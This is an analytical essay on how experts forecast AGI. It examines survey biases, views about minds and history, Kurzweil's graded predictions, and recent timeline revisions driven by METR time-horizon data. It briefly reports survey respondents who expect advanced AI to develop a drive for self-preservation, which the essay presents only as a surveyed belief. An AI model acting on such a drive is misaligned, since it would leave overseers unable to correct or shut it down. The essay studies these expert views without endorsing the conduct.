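A forecaster who drops the religious tone may still rely on assumptions that engineers cannot check. Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that this is common. They divide the debate into "transformationalists," who largely assume that AI could soon match people across a wide range of tasks and transform society, and "skeptics," who doubt that it can or will. They set aside whether the change would be good.

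Transformationalists and sceptics can each be strong or weak. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, think the transformation is inevitable. Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because he thinks it is likely but says that current trends might stop or superintelligence might be infeasible. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but use different models. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making.

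A strong sceptic therefore hasn't predicted a late date, just as someone who says nobody can tell when a volcano will erupt hasn't said it won't erupt this year.

According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree on three questions that technical knowledge can't settle. The first is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and whether people could recognise one. The second is how much of the past a forecaster should study and how far ahead she can usefully look. The third is whether technology will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate.

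Some critics overstate what a forecaster has to assume. They say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that history follows much the same course over the long term and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Kurzweil does argue this, and he traces his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang. But someone who expects machines to do most AI research within three years only needs a recent trend to last that long, even if it stops right afterward.

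### Agreeing about machines, disagreeing about minds

Suppose Anna and Ben both give an 80% chance that AI will automate most scientific research by 2035. Anna is a functionalist and gives a 90% chance that such a system would have a mind. Ben thinks minds probably depend on living tissue, so he gives only a 10% chance that any machine could have one.

If a pollster asks how likely "machine minds" are to be doing most research by 2035, Anna should say 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and Ben 8% (0.8 × 0.1). A newspaper could report this as a ninefold disagreement among experts about the future of AI, even though Anna and Ben would give a university the same advice about how many laboratory staff to hire.

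Ben's view of minds would affect his forecast of automation only if he also believed that research requires a mind. If he were sure of that, he could give automation at most a 10% chance. If he thought it 50% likely, he could give at most 45% (half of 80% plus half of 10%). So a belief about minds can change a capability forecast a great deal, but only together with this premise, and one can ask people whether they accept it.

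*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about subjective experience, defined as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. Most of the public respondents thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. No capability on the list seemed to a majority of the researchers to require it.

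Most AI researchers therefore seem to reject the connecting premise, at least for those tasks. Many members of the public accept it, so their doubts about machine minds may well lower their expectations of what machines will do. Showing that this happens would require comparing each person's view of minds with their capability forecasts.

People who have thought hard about machine consciousness also mostly treat the two questions as separate. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others about "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will ever create one. But the median respondent gave only a 27.5% chance that one will exist before AGI, defined as a system that matches or outperforms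 people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Some respondents argued that valuable work doesn't require experience, and others that companies have stronger reasons to build capable systems than conscious ones. A few took the opposite view, including one who thought general intelligence requires emotions.

Several respondents also based their estimates of when digital minds would arrive partly on how soon they expected AI to advance. So if a critic finds that people who expect advanced AI early also believe in machine minds, the critic can't assume that the belief led to the forecast.

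### The target and the past

Views about the mind can enter a forecast through how it defines its target. In 2006, at a conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence"; 41% said never and another 41% said in more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint that vote beside their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Only seven of their 170 respondents said the chance of this would never reach 50%.

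The two surveys reached different people, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. But respondents asked about "every other aspect of human intelligence" may wonder whether that includes understanding a joke or feeling curious, a question that "most professions" doesn't raise. Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because words such as "singularity" would have associated their questionnaire with particular groups.

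The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when it doesn't mention minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that does every task better can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap must come from expected delays in using the machines or from how each question led people to think.

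A forecaster's view of history affects her choice of reference class, the past cases she treats as comparable. American manufacturing took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become noticeably more productive. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Someone who compares AI with electricity will expect decades to pass between the first capable machine and a changed economy, while someone who compares it with an app may expect very little delay. Both comparisons are about what happens after a technology exists, so they can't be used to estimate when the capable machine will be built.

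Earlier predictions about AI are another reference class. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 of them and couldn't distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to expect AGI in about 15 to 25 years, whatever year they made the prediction. Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 was about 27 years away when they collected it. This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, but not to expect a later one.

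Fisher and Severini's question about time frames is mostly about how large the reference class should be. Kurzweil uses the whole history of the universe. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. That caution is reasonable for an economist measuring productivity, but his estimate doesn't cover what happens after those ten years.

### Ceilings and curves

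Some sceptics think there is a limit to what machines can do. Fisher and Severini discuss the philosophers Searle and Colin McGinn, on whose view intelligence may be inherently biological. That view affects whether people should call a machine intelligent, but it doesn't limit the work the machine can do.

Other proposed ceilings do concern performance. One comes from the frame problem, the question of how a system can pick out the relevant facts without a separate rule for ignoring each irrelevant one. An assistant booking dinner for a vegetarian has to notice that the menu matters and the colour of the chairs doesn't. Another comes from Acemoglu, who argues that where nobody can say what a good outcome is, AI has to learn from what people did in similar situations and so won't do better than they did.

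Someone who is sure that only living things understand may find such ceilings easier to believe, but evidence for a ceiling has to come from what machines fail to do. Acemoglu's argument is also weaker for tasks with results that software can check. Software can check who won a chess game or whether a proof is valid, so a system can improve at chess or mathematics without copying people. His ceiling is more plausible for management, where people still argue years later about whether a decision was good.

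The choice of trend can matter as much as the ceiling. Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic, supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in that data, but Modis sees the middle of an S-curve because he thinks anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit.

Two people can look at the same data and disagree. In an invented example, two quantities start at 1 and at first double each period. One has no ceiling, and the other follows a standard S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000.

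| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five periods the curves differ by 3%, which a small measurement error could hide. After fifteen they differ by a factor of about 34. Early data can't show where the ceiling is, so the forecaster has to infer it from something else, perhaps the physics of chips or a general belief that all growth slows down.

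Modis used the general belief, and in one case that was unusually easy to check, it led him to a poor forecast. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, a figure he called notional. Nobody doubted that there was a ceiling, since adoption can't exceed 100%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet, so his estimate was about twenty points too low.

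Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. If that is their only disagreement, future data will settle it. Fisher and Severini call the dispute subjective. It largely is for anyone who has to decide now, because those data are not yet available, but that doesn't put the question outside science.

### Reading a new result

Prior beliefs also affect how much a forecaster learns from a new result. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so that memorising answers wouldn't help. By February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was scoring about 85% on the harder second version and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. One reader will see progress in abstract reasoning, while another who thinks real understanding takes more than processing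 information will suspect that the systems have only become good at this kind of puzzle.

Suppose both readers start at 50% on whether machines will soon solve unfamiliar research problems. The first thinks the scores are four times as likely if machines will soon do this as if they won't, so she moves to 80%. The second thinks they are only 1.25 times as likely and moves to about 56%. They now disagree by 24 points, though they saw the same scores and each reasoned correctly from their earlier beliefs. They could narrow the gap by agreeing in advance on a new kind of problem to test and on what score would change their minds.

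Without such an agreement, people may change their standards without noticing. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents worried about this with consciousness, pointing out that people would have regarded today's systems as conscious if the systems had suddenly appeared five or ten years earlier. Because the abilities arrived gradually, observers may have kept deciding that consciousness requires something more.

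Raising the standard may be justified for consciousness, since fluent conversation might never have been good evidence of it, but it is harder to justify for capability. Someone who said in 2020 that a machine would be capable once it could do a particular job should call it capable if it can now do that job, whatever she thinks is going on inside it.

### Did Bostrom inherit his dates?

Fisher and Severini's most specific charge is against Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini argue that Singularitarian thinking was so pervasive among AI researchers that the surveys probably passed it on with "an air of scientific credibility". They note that about 68% of the respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey came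 from conferences the two had run themselves.

The published results show each group separately, which makes it possible to test this. The last column gives the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching human level.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after |
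| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

The people at the conferences on general intelligence were only ten years more optimistic than the most-cited authors. The gap should have been much larger if enthusiasm for the Singularity had set the dates. Without the people at those conferences, the median would be close to 2050, which is still mid-century. The philosophy conference, which the surveyors also ran, was hardly a gathering of believers, since one of its keynote speakers was Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known philosophical critic.

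The charge is stronger for forecasts of what happens after human-level AI, the step closest to Good's intelligence explosion. Here the answers depended heavily on who was surveyed. The enthusiasts gave a 90% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI, while the most-cited authors gave 50%.

Fisher and Severini could answer that the cited authors had absorbed the same ideas without attending the same conferences. But they also quote the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of optimism like Kurzweil's. The 2006 vote also suggests scepticism. Opinion may have changed by 2012, but they give no evidence that it changed that much.

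Their complaint about who chose to reply is stronger. Dreyfus refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire", and other doubters may have deleted the email without saying why. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but the other 25 still didn't reply.

About 15 of the 29 cited authors who replied gave 2050 or earlier. Across all 100, the share who agreed with Bostrom's mid-century estimate could be anywhere from 15%, if all 71 who didn't reply expected a later date, to 86%, if they all expected 2050 or earlier. The surveyors also left people who answered "never" out of their medians. This hardly affects the 50% date, but 28 people said the chance would never reach 90%, so the published date of 2075 for that level is too early.

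The same problem affects surveys about minds. Caviola and Saad recruited largely through research groups and professional contacts, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 40% overall, about 50% among AI specialists and digital-minds researchers, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters, so inviting a different mix of people would have changed the overall median.

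Dreksler and colleagues tried to avoid mainly attracting people interested in consciousness by telling researchers only that their survey was about AI. Just 6.2% of the roughly 9,400 people invited took part, so the sample may still be unusual, though probably not for that reason. When asked for the year by which AI with subjective experience would be as likely as not to exist, the median researcher said 2050. Caviola and Saad's median respondent also gave even odds by 2050. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because Caviola and Saad used a stricter criterion, asking only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

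### Beliefs that go together

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at which beliefs go together, whereas the surveys discussed so far mostly show what people believe. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 replied, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with technical terms.

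People fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The group that saw AI as a tool also knew fewer AI safety terms.

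These results measure attitudes to risk and provide little information about when researchers expect AGI. The "timelines" in Field's clusters record when respondents think people *should* build AGI, not when they expect it. A researcher who wants it as fast as possible may still think it will take fifty years. The statement closest to a forecast was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% accepted, but it combines a guess about how far away AGI is with a judgement about what deserves worry.

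One statement concerned minds. It was that some AIs, now or in the future, may be "moral patients" whose welfare people should care about. 57% agreed, and Field reports that this belief correlated little with the others. If views about minds explained the whole dispute, one would expect a stronger correlation. Field also says that support was similar across professions, but his table shows safety researchers averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale and academics 3.29. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

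Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the literature. People more familiar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different aims will pursue some of the same sub-goals, were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Reading the literature may make people worry, but worried people may also read more of it, and a fellowship in AI safety attracts people who are both worried and well read on the subject.

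The survey included an experiment that could have shown causation. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings, including a piece on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a *Wired* article as a baseline, then asked about the same beliefs again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading an article for a few minutes is also a weak test of whether a lifelong view of machines shapes someone's judgement.

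Longer attempts at persuasion haven't worked much better. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Sarma and colleagues describe, expert forecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. This result doesn't establish why they disagreed.

### The case for technical disagreement

Many AI researchers would say the main dispute is about whether present methods are good enough, not about mind and history. Sarma and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, take broadly this view in a review whose prose was mostly written by language models under human direction. They say the central disagreement in AGI forecasting, which they call the "capability crux", is whether larger versions of today's systems, with more data and modest improvements, will reach general intelligence or whether somebody has to invent a new approach.

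Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun both believe that a machine can reach human-level ability, but they disagree about what kind of machine could do it. In 2024, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, partly because AI systems that are good at programming and research would help to produce their successors. The same year, LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He thinks language models can't reach that level because they lack a model of the world and can't plan, and he has proposed another kind of network that would learn by observing.

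Some economists differ from both on how quickly AI would change the economy. They accept that very capable systems may come soon but expect regulation, retraining and the building of factories and robots to slow their effects. This disagreement can add decades to a forecast of economic change without involving any view about the mind.

The evidence suggests that technical questions explain experts' disagreement about forecasts better than views about the mind do. Nearly all of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought digital minds were possible in principle, but their dates varied widely. No task on Dreksler and colleagues' list was thought by most researchers to require subjective experience. Field's respondents were divided over the technical question of whether existing methods can produce AGI. Only 27% agreed that they can, and safety researchers were much more likely to agree than academics.

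Views about history are harder to separate from technical ones. Whether larger models will keep improving depends partly on measurable things, such as how much good text remains to train them on. One estimate is that the public supply will run out between 2026 and 2032. But where there are no measurements, forecasters must still judge whether engineers will get past the next obstacle, as they usually have with chips, or get stuck, as they have several times with AI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of this disagreement may come from views about how technology usually develops, as Fisher and Severini suspect, and some from ordinary differences in judgement.

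None of these studies measured how much each kind of belief affects the dates a person forecasts. To find out, researchers could ask the same experts about minds, history, present methods and expected dates, and see which answers best predict the dates. To show cause, they could also randomly assign half the experts to estimate when a machine will "understand" biology well enough to run a laboratory, and the other half to estimate when a machine will run one as productively as a good biologist. If the first group gave much later dates, the word "understand" would be the cause.

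## Dated predictions and the evidence for rapid progress

Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date arrives, whatever the forecaster believes about minds or history. Readers can therefore tell a forecast from a prophecy by what its author does, without guessing at motives. A forecaster names a date or range of dates, says what would count as success, gives evidence others can examine, and revises the forecast when it turns out wrong.

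Kurzweil has met most of this standard at least once. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to charity. Under the rules of the bet, three judges will each spend two hours in typed conversation with the machine and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the machine has to fool at least two of the judges.

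Other predictions have a date but can't be graded. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, nobody will be able to tell how wrong he was, because that would count against him if he meant 60% but hardly at all if he meant 5%.

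Besides a date and a willingness to revise it, a forecaster needs evidence that could have come out differently. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by March 1844. When that date passed, his followers recalculated and settled on 22 October. Miller had a date, an unmistakable test, and evidence that he published at length. But his evidence was an ancient text, and nothing observed before the day itself could have changed the answer.

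### The flood that didn't come

People who expect failed prophets to become more fervent usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists and their assistants had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, the group decided that its faith had saved the world and began looking for converts, which it had hardly done before. The psychologists explained this as a way of reducing "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

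In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using Festinger's newly unsealed papers. He found that the group had looked for converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. They made up psychic messages, and Riecken, whom the group took for a spiritual authority, later admitted that he had triggered the climactic events. Thomas Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

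Martin did go on to lead another spiritual group, so she hadn't given up everything. Most Millerites drifted away after October 1844, but a minority decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and some of them founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. These cases don't support a general law that believers become more committed when a prediction fails, so a critic has to look at what AI forecasters did when their dates passed, not assume that they reacted this way.

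### Old predictions, graded

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

Some sceptics were about as far off in the other direction as Simon and Newell, who expected progress about four times too fast. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 19 years later, in about a fifth of the time Hut had suggested.

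Sceptics have also made claims that are hard to grade. Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and lost to one two years later. He could fairly say that he was describing the programs of 1965 rather than making a prediction. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he defends it as being about the limits of pure scaling, and credits much of the recent progress to added tools such as code interpreters. That may be right, but the original claim came with no date or test, so he can defend it for as long as engineers keep adding anything besides scale.

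Critics often suspect that enthusiasts choose dates they can live to see. Brooks says that Pattie Maes, his colleague at MIT, collected public predictions of the date by which a mind could be downloaded into a computer, and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later called this the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

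Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used their database of AI predictions to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths. They compared each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no clustering just before the expected death. Showing that most dates fall within the predictor's lifetime isn't enough to support the law. A forty-year-old who says "in twenty years", as many people in the database did, will probably be alive then, even if the guess had nothing to do with death. For the law to hold, old predictors would have to give nearer dates than young ones.

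Both results may be correct, because Maes asked about escaping death, while Armstrong and Sotala looked at human-level AI. If her informal survey was representative, a wish to survive influenced the dates predicted for uploading but not those for human-level AI. We would expect this if the critics are right about the hope of escaping death but wrong to extend their criticism to the hope of human-level AI.

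In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. Armstrong had volunteers assess the book's predictions for 2009, and they judged about half right and half wrong. He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 assessors, who judged more than half of the 105 statements plainly false.

Getting half of his ten-year predictions right is a respectable score for Kurzweil, given how specific they were, though it is much lower than the score he gave himself. His twenty-year record is poor, but some of the predictions he missed were only too early. He wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers, which was a stretch in 2019 but is common in 2026. That is a partial success as a forecast of what would happen, but the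 timing was wrong, and this matters because Kurzweil is famous for his dates.

### Is the Singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly made a subtler objection to Kurzweil's dates in a 2006 essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near". He argued that from any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep, so people at every date will think the great change is just ahead of them.

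He is right about the curve. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every *d* years, its value at time *t* is 2^(*t*/*d*). Moving *s* years along the curve multiplies every value by the same number, 2^(*s*/*d*), so the curve looks the same as before once the vertical axis is relabelled. The "knee" where the curve seems to turn upward depends only on where the graph ends.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded this but denied that it mattered. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million and then 40 million, the curve had the same shape but the consequences were far greater. He also agreed that nobody should extend his chart of milestones into the future. Both its axes are logarithmic, and one measures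 time before the present. The present is infinitely far away on such an axis, so the line appears to lead to the present whenever somebody draws it.

Kurzweil's answer works if the forecaster names a fixed level. If *L* is the level at which something important happens, *H* is today's level and *d* is the doubling time, the remaining time is *d* × log₂(*L*/*H*). As long as the doubling time holds, the remaining time falls by one year every year and the predicted date stays the same. But if someone always expects the change "a few more doublings from here", the predicted date keeps moving later, and Kelly's objection defeats that kind of prediction. Many people seem to have made such predictions, since forecasts of fifteen to twenty-five years recur in Armstrong and Sotala's database.

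If forecasters were still doing this, their dates would slip by about a year every year. Recently the dates have moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues point out that the survey median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task came 13 years earlier than the median from a survey taken only a year before. The expected wait thus fell from 38 years to 24. (ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. The later one dates from 2023, so 2047 is already an old answer.)

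Smaller groups have revised more often. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published the scenario "AI 2027", whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. In November the project revised its forecasts again, for a "superhuman AI researcher" that the best human research team couldn't replace. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has also moved its date for superhuman AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

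| Forecaster | Event | Earlier date | Later date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November 2026) |

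These dates aren't receding, as they would be if Kelly were right. But they reflect changes of opinion, and forecasters read one another. Whether the changes were justified depends on what prompted them.

### A forecast that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" had machines taking over all coding and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had expected scores on one coding test to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue came in slightly above their prediction. They also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. By then Kokotajlo's median forecast for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was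 in the early 2030s, both later than in the scenario. In July they raised their estimate of the pace of progress from about 65% to about 75% of what they had predicted.

They graded themselves, as Kurzweil did, but they published each prediction with its result, and gave themselves a mediocre mark.

The April revision moved the dates earlier again. The group gave several reasons, including faster measured progress and a lower requirement for an automated coder. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. After using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year. That change removes about 1.6 doublings of task length, or roughly six months at the four-month doubling time he was using. So perhaps a third of an eighteen-month shift came from his judgement of how much ability was enough, which may be sound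 but can't be checked against measured progress.

The November revision was larger, and its main cause was a report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4%.

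They then tried several simple methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and extending the staff-reported speed-up gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will do all white-collar work before 2028.

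This is a forecast by every test above, and readers will soon be able to check it. But the methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The group's scenario also overestimated progress in 2025, and its later model underestimated the speed-up of 2026, so the new forecast could be wrong in either direction. The evidence fails one part of the standard, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it would help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who takes short timelines very seriously, told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

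Other well-informed people agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought that many people should have revised their dates months before they did, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

### From one hour to 27

The case for rapid progress doesn't need the report on Anthropic, or any view about minds. METR also tests models that anyone can use. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. Suppose a model completes two-thirds of the tasks that take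 people half an hour and one-third of those that take two hours. A curve fitted to its results will cross 50% at about an hour. (The model itself may need only minutes.)

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. An increase from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months.

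METR's own estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. At that rate, one hour would have grown to 47 hours, not 27. The estimates differ because METR fits a trend through many models, whereas the simple calculation uses only the first and last, and because the tasks changed in between. Changing the tasks changes every model's score, as METR had found in January when it replaced its first set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196 days.

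| Estimate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, long-run average as of August 2025 | about 210 days |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | about 185 days |
| Greenblatt, 2025 to August | about 135 days |
| METR's first tasks, since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR's second tasks, since 2023 | 131 days |
| One hour to 27 hours, March 2025 to November 2026 | about 128 days |
| METR, November 2026 | about 110 days |

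The first three rows come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). He had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August, and wrote the post to say that it hadn't.

All the recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter than the old average, and the differences among them hardly matter for many forecasts. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 6.2 doublings above 27 hours. Models would reach it in the autumn of 2028 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, in early 2029 if it is 4.2 months, and in the middle of 2030 if it goes back to 210 days. Anyone who thinks it will take until 2050 must expect the trend to break, and should explain why.

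### What a time horizon leaves out

Single measurements are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress.

Multiplying the length of a task by ten doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models' horizons were already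 longer than 30 minutes by then.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A computer scores every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires working with anyone else. He concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong. If real work is ten times as hard as the tasks, models are 3.3 doublings behind where the graph puts them, which is about a year at the current pace. His objection would be stronger if the gap were growing.

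Marcus complains that 50% is a low bar, since an employee who failed half the time wouldn't last. He is right about unsupervised work. But where checking an answer is cheap, a tool that succeeds half the time can be very useful. Three independent tries at 50% give at least one success 87.5% of the time. (Real failures aren't independent, so the true figure is lower.)

A METR researcher forecast that at the end of 2026, agents would still fail about half of the tasks that take a person 24 hours, but later withdrew the forecast as too low in the post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. METR's later figure of 27 hours, on its new tasks, was quite close to the withdrawn forecast of 24.

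### The fall in prediction error

A second line of evidence, which doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, is how well language models predict text. Developers train a model to do this, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, before they teach it to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the average prediction error of the company's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91 (40%), and a 2026 model scored about 0.76 (47%).

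Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

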